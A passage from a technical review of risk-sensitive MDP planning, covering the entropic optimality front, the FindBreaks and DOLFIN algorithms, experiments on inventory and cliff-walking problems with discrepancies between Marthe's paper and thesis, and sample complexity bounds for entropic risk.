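The gap shrinks to zero at a breakpoint, so without a minimum step the search would approach the breakpoint in ever smaller steps and never cross it.

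Step 4 of the published pseudocode has β where it should have |β|. When β is negative, this makes the first of the step's two options negative, so the larger is always ε. A program that followed the pseudocode literally would still find the breakpoints, but it would search a uniform grid and save almost no computation.

The table follows the search on S and L with ε = 0.01. It leaves out eight evaluations between −2.006 and −3.879.

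| β | Value of L | Value of S | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.020 | −0.500 | 0.960 |
| −0.960 | −0.059 | −0.616 | 0.267 |
| −1.227 | −0.082 | −0.645 | 0.345 |
| −1.572 | −0.128 | −0.679 | 0.434 |
| −2.006 | −0.216 | −0.717 | 0.503 |
| −3.879 | −0.824 | −0.827 | 0.010 (minimum) |
| −3.889 | −0.826 | −0.827 | 0.010 (minimum) |
| −3.899 | −0.829 | −0.827 | 0.010 (minimum) |

At −3.899, S has overtaken L, so the search records a breakpoint there, though the true value is −3.892. The steps then grow again, and the search reaches −8 after 30 evaluations. Marthe and colleagues report 22 evaluations for their version of the problem, which has gains instead of losses and positive β. Their implementation takes longer steps because it replaces w with the distance from an action's value to the extreme return. A plain grid with a spacing of 0.01 takes 800 evaluations.

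The saving grows with precision. Near the breakpoint, the gap is proportional to the remaining distance, so each step in this example covers almost half of that distance. Dividing ε by ten therefore adds only about ten evaluations, whereas it multiplies the number a plain grid needs by ten. On random problems with eight actions and 20 possible rewards, Marthe and colleagues measured savings of up to 35 times at the finest precision they tried, ε = 0.001.

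With a minimum step, the theorem no longer guarantees that the optimal action stays the same within each step, so the search can miss one. If N lost 1 with probability 0.2499 instead of 0.1, it would be best only for β between −3.8914 and −3.8922, and a search with ε = 0.01 would probably miss it. The effect on entropic value is small, because the reported action falls short of the best by at most εw/|β|, or about 0.005 here. But the loss may be much larger for a planner who then selects by CVaR or VaR, because these measures can differ widely between two actions with nearly equal entropic values.

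Two runs on the same kind of inventory problem suggest that this happens in practice. Marthe's run found 18 policies with ε = 0.01, while the earlier paper reported 20 with ε = 0.001.

If two actions have the same return distribution and no other action is better, the gap is zero at every β, so the search never takes more than the minimum step. The planner can prevent this by removing duplicate actions before the search.

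### DOLFIN

DOLFIN (Distributional Optimality Front Iteration), Marthe and colleagues' algorithm for the full front, runs FindBreaks separately in each state, so two nearly equal actions slow the search only in their own state. If the search covered the whole MDP at once, the smallest gap anywhere would set the length of every step, as in the interval theorem.

It works backwards in time, like ordinary dynamic programming, but keeps a list of β-intervals. Within each interval, the policy for all later days is fixed. The return distribution of every action today is then fixed too, and choosing the best action in a state is a single decision of the kind that FindBreaks can handle. In outline:

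```
start with one interval, from β_min to 0
set the return after the last day to 0 in every state
for each day, from the last to the first:
    for each interval:
        for each state:
            for each action:
                combine the stored distributions of the next states
                and add today's reward
            run FindBreaks on these distributions within the interval
        cut the interval wherever the best action changes in any state
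        for each piece and each state:
            store the best action and its return distribution
return all pieces, with their policies and return distributions
```

In a two-day example, a planner chooses between S and L each day, and L's large loss is 2.01 on the first day and 2 on the second. The algorithm starts with the second day and splits the range from −8 to 0 at −3.89. For the first day, it finds that the best choice changes at −3.85, within the interval where the planner will choose L on the second day (−3.89 to 0). It finds no change in the other interval. This gives three policies: L on both days, S followed by L, and S on both days.

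Some cuts don't change the return from the start state, because the policy never reaches the state where the action changes. The planner can merge the pieces on either side of these cuts at the end.

Storing return distributions lets FindBreaks compute an entropic value at a new β with one sum over the stored returns instead of a new sweep through the later days. Once the front is complete, the planner can also apply any risk measure directly to the stored return distribution of each policy on it.

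The front also makes proxy optimisation more reliable. The policy is fixed within each interval, and for a fixed policy the quantity maximised to compute EVaR is concave in 1/|β|, so a simple search finds the best value in each interval. The same approach works for the Chernoff bound on a threshold probability, because the function to minimise is convex in β.

If the front has B breakpoints, DOLFIN calls FindBreaks on the order of |X| · H · B times. For the inventory problem, with 11 stock levels, ten days and 18 policies, that is about 2,000 calls. Marthe observed that each call takes time proportional to the number of actions, times a factor that grows more slowly than 1/ε. If B grows in proportion to |X|H, as the result on local changes suggests, the number of calls grows with the square of |X|H. The only proven bound on B in terms of |X|, |A| and H alone is the one given earlier, which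 is too large to give a useful worst-case guarantee for the running time.

Theory also does not supply the lower limit β_min in a practical form, and Marthe lets the user choose it. A planner who only wants EVaR to within δ can set β_min to log(α)/δ, the end of the grid. For other measures, a limit too close to zero may exclude the most cautious policies.

Handling the return distributions may be the most computationally demanding part, since the number of possible returns can grow exponentially with the horizon. The test problems avoid this growth. In the inventory problem, profits are whole multiples of one unit, and ten days allow only about 600 different totals. In the cliff grid world, the reward arrives only when the agent reaches the goal or falls, so an episode of 15 steps has fewer than 20 possible returns. For larger problems, Marthe suggests approximating each distribution with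 a fixed number of points. For a fixed policy, the resulting error in measures such as CVaR falls in proportion to the resolution.

The need to store return distributions weakens the case for DOLFIN on problems with small whole-number rewards. The exact recursions for threshold probabilities, VaR and CVaR store one number for each state and remaining target, and there is about one relevant target for each possible return. A computer that can store the distributions can therefore usually run the exact recursions as well. Each recursion takes a single sweep, while DOLFIN repeats its work for every interval. Marthe acknowledges that DOLFIN does not reduce the complexity for measures such as VaR, where whole distributions are the bottleneck. However, DOLFIN gives the planner a short list of Markov policies to compare under any measure, including one without an exact recursion.

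The planner can also run a new entropic sweep at each β to search for breakpoints without storing distributions. This avoids the exponential growth, but the planner must then use the smallest gap in the whole MDP and still evaluate the policies afterwards.

### How many breakpoints there are

The amount of computation in every case depends on the number of breakpoints, so Marthe and colleagues counted them in randomly generated single-decision problems. The rewards took evenly spaced values between 0 and 1, with probabilities drawn uniformly from all possible distributions. The search covered β from −15 to 15 with a precision of 0.01, which includes risk-seeking preferences. Each average is over 100 problems.

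| Setting | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actions, with 10 reward values | 1.25 | 1.9 | 2.19 | 2.36 |
| Number of reward values, with 10 actions | 1.42 | 1.66 | 1.93 | 2.05 |

Increasing the number of actions or reward values tenfold less than doubled the average number of breakpoints. For 50 actions and ten reward values, the theoretical bound is 25,000, about ten thousand times the observed average. The setting with ten actions and ten reward values appears in both rows, with averages of 1.9 and 1.66. Differences of about 0.25 may therefore be due to chance, but the slow growth is still clear.

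Random distributions may not be typical of the problems people care about, which designers often build to include choices between safe and risky actions. The counts for full MDPs are higher but still modest. Besides the inventory problem, Marthe built an artificial MDP with four states, two actions and ten steps, in which most transitions have different rewards, and found 16 policies on its front. Both problems have many fewer policies on the front than combinations of state and time step, of which this MDP has 40 and the inventory problem has 110. Two problems are too few to establish how the number of policies grows.

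### How much work the search saves

Marthe used the four-state MDP to compare the grid of Hau and colleagues with and without FindBreaks. With FindBreaks, the planner skips any grid value within the guaranteed range of a β it has already solved. The table gives the number of entropic evaluations for each EVaR accuracy δ.

| δ | Grid | Grid with FindBreaks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 1.0 |
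| 0.1 | 117 | 117 | 1.0 |
| 0.06 | 321 | 320 | 1.0 |
| 0.03 | 1,281 | 675 | 1.9 |
| 0.01 | 11,514 | 1,411 | 8.2 |
| 0.006 | 31,982 | 1,817 | 17.6 |
| 0.003 | 127,923 | 2,371 | 54.0 |

All seven grid counts equal w² log(1/α)/(8δ²) with α = 0.1 and w = 2, rounded up, plus one for β = 0. Reducing δ from 0.01 to 0.003 multiplies the grid size by 11, but the combined method needs only 68% more evaluations. Once the planner has located the breakpoints, a finer grid mostly adds β values at which the policy is already known.

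At δ = 0.1 or coarser there is no saving, because neighbouring grid values are farther apart than the ranges that the theorem guarantees. Planners may be content with such coarse accuracy. If the returns span a range of 2, as the counts suggest, δ = 0.1 is 5% of that range. Hau and colleagues typically needed 20 to 50 solves, which also suggests coarse grids, on which FindBreaks would probably save little. However, a coarse grid guarantees only a good EVaR, and it can miss policies on the front that are better by the measure the planner cares about.

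Marthe and colleagues compared the number of entropic evaluations DOLFIN needs with the number needed by an evenly spaced grid of the same precision. The saving reached a factor of about 15 on the inventory problem and about 100 on the cliff problem. An evenly spaced grid is a weak baseline, because it uses as many evaluations at strong caution, where the policy rarely changes, as at mild caution. The saving also shrinks as the number of breakpoints rises, since the search must take short steps around each one.

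Evaluation counts don't fully measure the resources an algorithm uses. An evaluation takes much less computation with stored distributions, but the counts omit the time and memory needed to build them. Marthe reports that the planning experiments each ran in a few seconds on a standard laptop, but the problems had at most a few dozen states, and how the savings change with the size of the MDP remains an open question.

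## Experiments comparing the front with proxy optimisation

The front is worth computing only if it contains a better policy than the one proxy optimisation finds. Marthe and colleagues tested this on two small problems, managing a shop's stock and walking beside a cliff. Unless stated otherwise, the results below come from Marthe's thesis, which repeats the 2025 paper's experiments and corrects an error, but there are new questions about some of its numbers.

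### Why front selection cannot lose

Proxy optimisation returns a policy on the entropic front. Front selection compares all the policies on that front by the chosen measure, so it cannot do worse than proxy optimisation.

This holds even when the EVaR objective keeps rising as β goes to minus infinity, as it did with S in the hand calculation, so that no β is best. A single policy is optimal for all sufficiently negative β, and the search ends with that policy, which is also on the front.

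The policy with the best mean is also on the front, since it is optimal at β = 0. Front selection therefore never does worse than this policy, although proxy optimisation can. Hau and colleagues tested EVaR optimisation on a gambling problem in which a player starts with 7, makes bets that win with probability 0.7, and earns a reward in every round after reaching 10. The policy with the best mean had a 10% quantile of 12.60, so front selection would have achieved at least that. The EVaR policy had a 10% quantile of 10.80.

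A numerical search can miss part of the front, but a planner who has also run proxy optimisation can restore the guarantee by adding the resulting policy to the candidates.

### Inventory: large ratios, small amounts

The shop in this experiment holds at most 10 units, starts empty and trades for ten days. Each day's demand follows a binomial distribution with ten trials and success probability 1/2. Each unit sold brings in 4, each unit in stock at the start of the day costs 1 to store, and each order costs 3 plus 2 per unit. Marthe divides each day's profit by 40 to keep the rewards between −1 and 1.

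One run of DOLFIN found 18 policies on the front. Marthe compared front selection with proxy optimisation, the policy with the best mean, and a nested risk measure. The nested method applies the risk measure at every step, for example by taking the CVaR of today's profit plus tomorrow's nested value. A plain backward sweep can optimise this nested value, but that value is not the CVaR of the total profit. Averaging over the worst tenth of outcomes on two successive days puts most of the weight on very rare combinations of bad days. This makes the method too cautious, and the excess caution grows with the horizon.

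The table gives the probability that the season's profit is at or below a threshold, which is a share of the best achievable mean.

| Threshold | Front selection | Proxy optimisation | Best mean | Proxy ÷ front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.26 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.33 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.11 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.85 |
| 0.33 | 8.40 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.18 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.24 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.40 |
| 0.5 | 3.26 × 10⁻³ | 3.28 × 10⁻³ | 5.73 × 10⁻³ | 1.01 |
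| 0.66 | 3.91 × 10⁻² | 3.91 × 10⁻² | 4.62 × 10⁻² | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 8.78 × 10⁻² | 8.78 × 10⁻² | 9.77 × 10⁻² | 1.00 |

At the lowest threshold, front selection has a little over half the risk of proxy optimisation and about a ninth of the risk of the best-mean policy. At thresholds of two thirds of the mean or higher, the two risk-averse methods do equally well.

The ratio of 1.85 makes the gain look larger than it is, because such bad seasons are already very rare under the proxy's policy. Front selection prevents one bad season in about 93,000. Interpolating between the first two rows on a logarithmic scale, we estimate that front selection would have the proxy's probability of 2.33 × 10⁻⁵ if the threshold rose to about 0.28. The gain is thus worth roughly 3% of the mean profit. Proxy optimisation alone achieves 89% of the reduction in risk that front selection achieves over the best-mean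 policy.

The nested method did much worse. With the threshold at a quarter of the best mean, its probability of missing the threshold was 1.54 × 10⁻³, more than 100 times that of front selection. It was certain to miss any threshold of half the best mean or higher.

For CVaR, front selection scores 1.14 at α = 0.05 and 1.21 at α = 0.1, compared with 1.13 and 1.20 for proxy optimisation. At α = 0.2 and 0.5, the two methods have the same rounded scores. The 2025 paper reports more digits, which show a gain of 0.8% at α = 0.05, 0.3% at 0.1, less than 0.1% at 0.2 and zero at 0.5.

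The front achieves a VaR of 1.25 against the proxy's 1.22 at α = 0.05, and 1.33 against 1.30 at α = 0.1, with no difference at the higher levels. Since total profits are multiples of 1/40, or 0.025, each of these gains is the smallest possible. The best-mean policy also scores 1.33 at α = 0.1, so optimising the proxy again did worse than ignoring risk.

Small gains are plausible here because the season's profit is the sum of ten moderate daily profits, so it has the thin tails that suit EVaR.

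### Cliff: choosing a route

The second problem is a grid world, a standard test in reinforcement learning. An agent has 15 steps to walk along the edge of a cliff to a goal. With probability 0.1, a step goes in a random direction. Falling off the cliff gives a return of −0.5, and running out of time gives 0. Reaching the goal at step h gives 1 − h/30, so earlier arrivals give higher returns.

As expected, the best route becomes more cautious as β decreases. At β = 10, which favours gambles, the agent walks along the cliff edge. At β = −5, it takes a longer route away from the cliff. At β = −10, it stays away from the cliff and no longer tries to reach the goal.

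A rough calculation explains why it gives up. Suppose that the agent is near the goal and that the final approach carries a 2.5% chance of a fall and otherwise pays 0.6. Staying where it is pays 0 for certain, so E[exp(βR)] is 1. For the final approach, the expectation is

0.025 · exp(−0.5β) + 0.975 · exp(0.6β).

This is 0.35 at β = −5 and 3.7 at β = −10. Lower is better, so the agent goes for the goal at −5 and stays away at −10. With these numbers, it switches at about β = −7.4. A planner who had fixed β at −10 in advance would get a robot that doesn't do its job, which few designers would want. With the whole front, the planner can see the β at which this starts.

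Marthe measured two probabilities for each method. The risk of a fall was 3.72% with front selection, 3.85% with proxy optimisation and 4.50% with the best-mean policy. The risk of not reaching the goal, which includes falls, was 4.65%, 4.67% and 4.84% respectively. Front selection matched the exact optimum for both risks.

The match for falls follows from theory, because a fall is the worst possible return and the policy at the cautious end of the front always has the lowest probability of the worst return among Markov policies. No theorem guarantees the match for reaching the goal, so that match is real evidence.

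Theory also casts doubt on the proxy's result for falls. At a threshold of −0.5, the Chernoff bound is

E[exp(β(R + 0.5))],

and as β goes to minus infinity this tends to the probability of a fall. An exact search would therefore end with the same policy as front selection, at 3.72%. The reported 3.85% most likely comes from a search that stopped too early or used too few values of β. The difference says little about the quality of the proxy itself.

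The results for CVaR and VaR are:

| Measure | Method | α = 0.05 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.2 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR | Front selection | −0.37 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| CVaR | Proxy optimisation | −0.39 | −0.08 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| CVaR | Best mean | −0.43 | 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| VaR | Front selection | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| VaR | Proxy optimisation | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
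| VaR | Best mean | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.76 |

Front selection picks a policy separately for each entry, and no single policy on the front achieves both the lowest fall rate (3.72%) and the lowest rate of missing the goal (4.65%). A policy that did would have a CVaR of at least −0.34 at α = 0.05, but the best CVaR on the front is −0.37. A designer therefore has to choose between falling less often and reaching the goal more often.

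### The gain at different risk levels

Marthe concludes from the inventory results that the advantage of front selection shrinks as the risk level becomes less strict. This is true of both the threshold probabilities and CVaR in that problem, but it is a tendency with exceptions. In the cliff problem, the CVaR gain rises from 0.02 at α = 0.05 to 0.19 at α = 0.1, then disappears at α = 0.2. The gain in the choice between S and L also rose and then fell.

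The fall rates in the cliff experiment may explain why the gain peaks at α = 0.1. Every policy falls in at least 3.72% of episodes, so falls make up about three quarters of the worst 5% whatever the planner does, which leaves little room for improvement at α = 0.05. In the worst 10%, falls account for less than half of the outcomes, and whether the agent reaches the goal in the rest matters more.

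The EVaR policy fails to reach the goal more often than the best-mean policy. At α = 0.05 its VaR is 0, so the worst 5% of episodes contains only falls and episodes that ran out of time, and a CVaR of −0.39 means that it falls in about 3.9% of all episodes. If it falls about as often at α = 0.1, its CVaR of −0.08 implies that it also runs out of time in about 4% of episodes, compared with only 0.3% for the best-mean policy. The EVaR policy therefore falls in 0.6 percentage points fewer episodes but runs out of time in almost 4 points more, which is a poor trade-off for someone who cares about the worst tenth of outcomes.

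Much of the gain in the cliff problem comes from having the best-mean policy among the candidates. A planner who ran proxy optimisation, compared its policy with the best-mean policy and kept the better one would get 0.16 of the 0.19 gain in CVaR at α = 0.1. For VaR, this check would match front selection at all four levels, including α = 0.05, where the gain is 0.53. It would not help with the inventory thresholds, because the proxy's policy is already better than the best-mean policy at each of them.

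### What policies with memory could add

Front selection considers only Markov policies, but the best policy for a threshold probability may depend on the reward accumulated so far. Marthe computed the exact optimum for the inventory thresholds using a state augmented with this reward. The thesis and the paper give different values for this optimum, although their numbers for all the other methods are identical.

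| Threshold | Front selection | Optimum in the thesis | Optimum in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.26 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.71 × 10⁻⁸ | 6.29 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.33 | 8.40 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.29 × 10⁻⁷ | 8.22 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.5 | 3.26 × 10⁻³ | 4.48 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.85 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.66 | 3.91 × 10⁻² | 7.85 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.65 × 10⁻² |
| 0.75 | 8.78 × 10⁻² | 3.59 × 10⁻³ | 4.47 × 10⁻² |

Front selection's risk at the lowest threshold is 188 times the optimum in the thesis but 20 times in the paper. The thesis's optimum values at 0.33 and 0.66 are exactly the paper's values at 0.25 and 0.5, which suggests that the optimum was computed for thresholds about a quarter lower in the thesis than in the paper. If so, at least one version compares the optimum with the other methods at the wrong threshold. Marthe does not explain the change.

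Either way, memory matters much more here than the choice between front selection and the proxy. Even by the paper's figures, a policy with memory is less likely to fall to 0.33 of the best mean than any policy on the front is to fall to 0.25 of it. Adding memory therefore gains at least 8% of the mean profit, compared with about 3% from moving from the proxy to the front.

The same table implies a gap in VaR between the front and the best policy with memory. Every policy on the front ends at or below 0.75 times the best mean with probability at least 8.78%, so none has a 5% quantile above that level. In both versions, the best policy with memory does so with probability below 5%, so its 5% quantile is above it.

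Remembering the accumulated reward helps in this problem because the shop's profit varies from day to day, so a manager with the same stock on the same day may be well ahead of the threshold or far behind it. In the cliff problem, the agent earns nothing until the episode ends, so the accumulated reward is zero whenever the agent has a choice to make, and remembering it does not help.

Marthe attributes the whole inventory gap to this limit on Markov policies, but did not compute the best Markov policy. Some of the gap could come from Markov policies that are better for the threshold but not on the front, as F was for CVaR in the earlier example.

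The inventory experiment does not include the exact optimum for VaR and CVaR, because Marthe ran into numerical problems when computing it. The exact recursions described earlier should work here, since this problem has only a few hundred possible totals. The exact optimum would be a more informative benchmark than the nested method.

In their work on quantile MDPs, Hau and colleagues measured the 25% quantile of the discounted return on seven problems and computed an upper bound on what any policy can achieve, with or without memory. They did not test front selection, but their results give an idea of how much it could gain on these problems. Front selection would do at least as well as the better of the EVaR policy and the best-mean policy, and it could not exceed the bound.

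| Problem | Best mean | EVaR proxy | Policy with memory | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff walk | −9.72 | −9.72 | −9.11 | −9.11 |
| Inventory 1 | 234.60 | 234.98 | 237.05 | 237.19 |
| Inventory 2 | 957.45 | 957.45 | 968.31 | 970.08 |
| Machine replacement | −2.95 | −2.95 | −2.84 | −2.79 |
| Population | −15,077.83 | −14,348.60 | −14,348.60 | −14,348.60 |
| River swim | 32.8 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
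| Gambler's ruin | 3.14 | 2.82 | 4.78 | 4.78 |

In the population and river problems, the EVaR policy reaches the bound, so selecting a policy from the front cannot improve on it. Selecting from the front could gain at most 0.9% and 1.3% in the two inventory problems, and would gain between 11% and 70% in gambler's ruin. Each policy's score is estimated from 10,000 simulated episodes, so the smallest differences may be noise. The scores also cover only one moderate risk level, and the gains could be larger further out in the tail.

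### Other differences between the paper and the thesis

The paper's finer search found 20 policies on the inventory front instead of 18. Front selection's scores at the five thresholds are the same to three digits in both versions. If Marthe recomputed the scores for the thesis, the two extra policies made no visible difference to them.

The thesis divides inventory returns by 40 and the paper does not, so dividing the paper's values by 40 should give those in the thesis. It does for the nested method, but the other three methods score about 0.32 higher in the thesis than this conversion gives, or roughly 13 undivided units. The problem seems to have changed without a new run of the nested method. As a result, the nested method's CVaR at α = 0.05 is 34% below that of front selection in the thesis but only 8% below it in the paper. The paper's comparison is probably fairer. The shift affects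 front selection and proxy optimisation about equally, so the small gain of one over the other appears in both versions.

In the cliff problem, the paper gives the proxy's risk of a fall as 3.38%, which is impossible because it is below the stated optimum of 3.72%. The thesis gives 3.85%. The paper's main text also puts the probability of a random step at 0.3, while its appendix and the thesis use 0.1.

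The nested method's cliff results look wrong in both versions. They include a VaR of −0.5 at α = 0.5, which means the agent falls in at least half of the episodes. But at this level the nested method uses the median outcome of each step, which is always the intended move. It should therefore plan as if there were no random steps and head straight for the goal, and with a 10% chance of a random step it should usually get there. Unless the implementation differs from the description, we can't learn anything about nested risk measures from this baseline.

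### Comparisons that are still missing

Neither the paper nor the thesis tests front selection on a coarse grid, which would be the most useful additional experiment. Hau and colleagues' EVaR algorithm already computes a policy for every β on its grid but keeps only one. A planner could instead evaluate each policy by CVaR and choose the best, without searching for breakpoints. If this did as well as the complete front, the gains reported above would support keeping all the computed policies, and would be weaker evidence for DOLFIN.

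The grid would still need sensible spacing. Hau and colleagues compared their grid with an evenly spaced one that had the same number of values between 0 and −10. The two did about equally well on four of their five problems, but on one inventory problem the CVaR at α = 0.1 was 47.8 with even spacing and 76.6 with their grid. The settings for that problem imply a grid of about 29 values, all between −0.016 and −0.46. An evenly spaced grid of that size has only one value in this range, near −0.36, so it misses most of the mildly cautious policies. The right range depends on the units of the reward, so a search that adapts its steps has a practical advantage.

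Both of Marthe's test problems are also small and hand-built, and each uses one setting of prices, probabilities and horizon. Marthe generated random decisions to count breakpoints but did not measure the gain from front selection on them. Without results on many MDPs, we can't tell whether the cliff's gain of 0.19 at α = 0.1 is typical or exceptional. The experiments don't cover large state spaces either, where the planner would have to approximate both the policies and their return distributions.

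Front selection also doesn't show how far the chosen policy is from the best one. *Long term sequential decision making under risk* (Mirzanejad, Bourdache and Mouaddib, 2026) addresses this for measures that weight outcomes by their rank in the return distribution, a family that includes CVaR. Like front selection, its method solves an easier substitute problem and evaluates the candidate policies by the measure of interest. It then refines the substitute and repeats, giving upper and lower bounds on the best achievable value at every stage, so the planner can stop when the gap is small enough. Comparing this method with the entropic front on the same problems would show whether the extra rounds find better policies or mainly confirm those front selection already has.

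## Statistical results when the model is learned from data

The methods described so far need the transition probabilities p(x′ | x, a). Someone who runs a new shop or tests a new robot must estimate them from records of what happened. Estimation errors matter most at the cautious end of the front, where the best policy depends on rare losses that the records may not contain.

### Losses missing from the sample

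In the earlier example, S loses 1 with probability 1/2, and L loses 2 with probability 1/100. Suppose the planner knows S's probabilities but estimates L's from 100 trials. In 37% of samples L never loses, and the planner concludes that L is best at every β. In another 37% L loses once, so the estimated probability equals the true one and the estimated breakpoint is correct, at −3.89. With two losses the estimated breakpoint is −3.18, and with three it is −2.75. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one loss, the planner needs 299 trials, or about 30,000 if the loss has a probability of 1/10,000.

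The estimate of the mean is much less affected, with a standard error of only 0.02 after 100 trials. But L's large loss contributes 7% of E[exp(βR)] at β = −1 and 99.9% at β = −6, so the estimate at β = −6 depends almost entirely on an event expected to occur once in those trials.

The usual estimate of entropic risk is the plug-in estimator, which replaces the expectation with an average over the n observed returns:

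(1/β) log[ (1/n) Σ exp(βR_i) ].

Marthe shows that the estimate converges to the true value but is biased. The average inside the logarithm is correct in expectation, but because the logarithm is concave, the logarithm of the average is too low in expectation (Jensen's inequality). Dividing by a negative β makes the estimate too high, so a policy looks safer than it is.

The table shows the size of this effect for L with 100 trials. The relative variance is the variance of exp(βR) divided by the square of its mean.

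| β | True value of S | True value of L | Average estimate for L | Relative variance for L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.62 | −0.062 | −0.060 | 0.36 |
| −2 | −0.72 | −0.215 | −0.187 | 12 |
| −4 | −0.83 | −0.857 | −0.597 | 93 |
| −6 | −0.88 | −1.233 | −0.818 | 99 |

At β = −4 and −6, S is the better action, but L looks better on average. Dividing the relative variance by n gives the squared relative error of the estimated expectation. With 100 trials, that error is about 6% at β = −1 and about 100% at β = −6.

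The planner may be unable to detect this from the data. If a sample contains no losses, its variance is zero, and so is the standard error the planner computes from it. Choosing the policy with the best estimate makes the estimate even more optimistic, because it favours policies whose losses happened not to occur in the sample.

A moderate CVaR is easier to estimate. At α = 0.1, each loss in the sample lowers L's estimated CVaR by 0.2, and S has a CVaR of −1. The planner therefore correctly chooses L unless the sample contains five or more losses, which happens in 0.3% of samples. At β = −6, the planner chooses wrongly in 37% of samples.

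### How many episodes a near-optimal policy takes

Sample complexity is the amount of data an algorithm needs to find, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose value is within ε of the best. Mortensen and Talebi (2025), in *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, studied it for discounted problems with a simulator that can generate a next state for any state and action. Their algorithm draws the same number of samples for every state-action pair, estimates the transition probabilities and runs value iteration on the estimated model. The number of samples it needs grows at most like exp(2|β|H), where H = 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon. They also proved that, in the worst case, any algorithm needs a number of samples that grows at least like exp(|β|H).

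Their objective applies the entropic risk measure to the value of the next state, with the same β at every step, and then multiplies the result by γ. This matches the entropic risk of the total return only when there is no discounting, because with discounting the β for the total return shrinks over time.

| \|β\|H | exp(\|β\|H) | exp(2\|β\|H) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.4 | 55 |
| 5 | 148 | 22,026 |
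| 10 | 22,026 | 485 million |

At one episode per second, the two factors in the last row correspond to six hours and 15 years, before multiplying by the number of states, the number of actions and 1/ε².

Essakine and Vernade (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification*, closed the exponential gap for problems with a finite horizon and no discounting. Their algorithm has no simulator and learns only from whole episodes that begin in a fixed state. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, rewards between 0 and 1, and a tolerance ε of at most 2/(|β|H|X|). It allows the transition probabilities to differ from step to step. Let G be the largest total reward that can occur in one episode. For β < 0, the number of episodes is then at most of the order of

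K · |X||A|H · log(3|X||A|H/δ) / (exp(|β|ε) − 1)², where K = (exp(|β|G) − 1)²/exp(|β|G),

apart from further logarithmic factors. For small ε this is roughly exp(|β|G) · |X||A|H/(β²ε²). Since G is at most H, the exponential growth matches the lower bound. If the only reward is a 1 at the end of the episode, G is 1 however long the episode lasts.

The theorem shows how the number of episodes needed grows, but its explicit constant exceeds 10²⁵, so it doesn't give a usable number. It also requires ε to be small. With 11 states, ten steps and β = −1, ε can be at most 0.018, although returns can range from 0 to 10.

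The exponent in the earlier bound was doubled because the analysis combined two worst cases that cannot occur together. If returns lie between 0 and H, then exp(βR) lies between m = exp(−|β|H) and 1. The earlier analysis allowed exp(βR) to vary over this whole range while its mean h was as small as m. But if h is close to m, exp(βR) is nearly always close to m, so its variance is small. By a standard inequality, the variance is at most (1 − h)(h − m), so the relative variance is at most (1 − m)²/(4m), or about exp(|β|H)/4.

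This maximum occurs when a total loss has a probability of about exp(−|β|H). The relative variance can be much lower in other problems. For L at β = −6, where the range of returns is 2, the maximum is about 41,000 but the actual value is 99.

Essakine and Vernade's lower bound uses an MDP with such a rare failure. The agent chooses when to set out, where to go and what to do there. It then ends up in a good state that gives a reward of 1 per step or a bad state that gives none. One combination of time, place and action has a slightly lower probability of failure than the others, and the agent must find it. If |β| times the number of rewarded steps is 10, a typical combination fails about once in 44,000 episodes, yet these failures contribute a third of E[exp(βR)]. The agent has to compare failure rates this small across a number of combinations proportional to |X||A|H.

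### How the algorithm explores

Essakine and Vernade call their algorithm Entropic-BPI, for "best policy identification". Before each episode, it estimates the transition probabilities from the transitions seen so far and works backwards through the time steps. For β < 0, a low E[exp(βR)] is good, so the algorithm subtracts a bonus from its estimate of this quantity for each state and action. The bonus is large if the agent has rarely tried the action in that state or if the estimated values of the possible next states differ widely.

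The agent then follows the policy that looks best under these optimistic estimates, so it tries an action either because the action seems good or because too little is known about it. The algorithm also uses the bonuses to bound how far the current policy can fall short of the best one, and it stops when this bound guarantees an error of at most ε.

The experiments used an eight-state MDP in which the agent can walk to a goal step by step or take risky shortcuts. The number of episodes grew roughly exponentially with β and with the horizon. However, every run used a positive β, which favours gambles, and a tolerance of 0.2, which is larger than the theorem allows for any setting. The experiments therefore do not directly test the result for cautious planners.

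*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) obtains the same improvement for the discounted problem with a simulator, using a similar variance argument. The paper reanalyses the 2025 algorithm without changing it and finds that the algorithm needs only about exp(|β|/(1 − γ)) samples. The upper and lower bounds still differ by a polynomial factor. For γ = 0.9, this factor is about 100 for estimating the optimal values and can be larger for finding a policy.

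### Accuracy over the whole range of β

A planner who wants the full front needs estimates that are accurate at every β simultaneously. Marthe's thesis gives bounds of this kind for n independent returns from one fixed policy, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let μ be the true entropic value at β, and define

d_β = [exp(β(μ + ε)) − exp(βμ)] / (exp(β) − 1).

For a single β, the probability that the plug-in estimate exceeds μ by more than ε is at most exp(−2n·d_β²). As β approaches 0, d_β tends to ε and the bound becomes Hoeffding's inequality for the mean.

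Let i be the smallest value of d_β over all β. The probability that the estimate is off by more than ε at one or more values of β is at most 2 exp(−2n·i²). Marthe's proof bounds the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the sample and the true one. If this gap is at most i, the estimate is within ε at every β, so the planner does not have to add up error probabilities over many values of β.

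The bound is useful only if i is positive. Marthe proves that i is positive when the best and worst possible returns both have positive probability, as they do for L. For an error of at most 0.2 in L's entropic value, which is a tenth of its range, i is about 0.0055, so the bound requires about 61,000 trials for 95% confidence. Marthe also gives a sharper bound for returns with only two values. With that bound, about 1,600 trials are enough for 95% confidence that the estimate does not overstate L's entropic value by more than 0.2 at any β.

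If returns are spread evenly between 0 and 1, i is zero and the bound says nothing. Marthe traces this to a step in the proof that replaces the return with a two-valued one, so the estimator itself may do better. The planner can still get a guarantee by restricting β to a range from B to 0, but the required number of samples grows in proportion to

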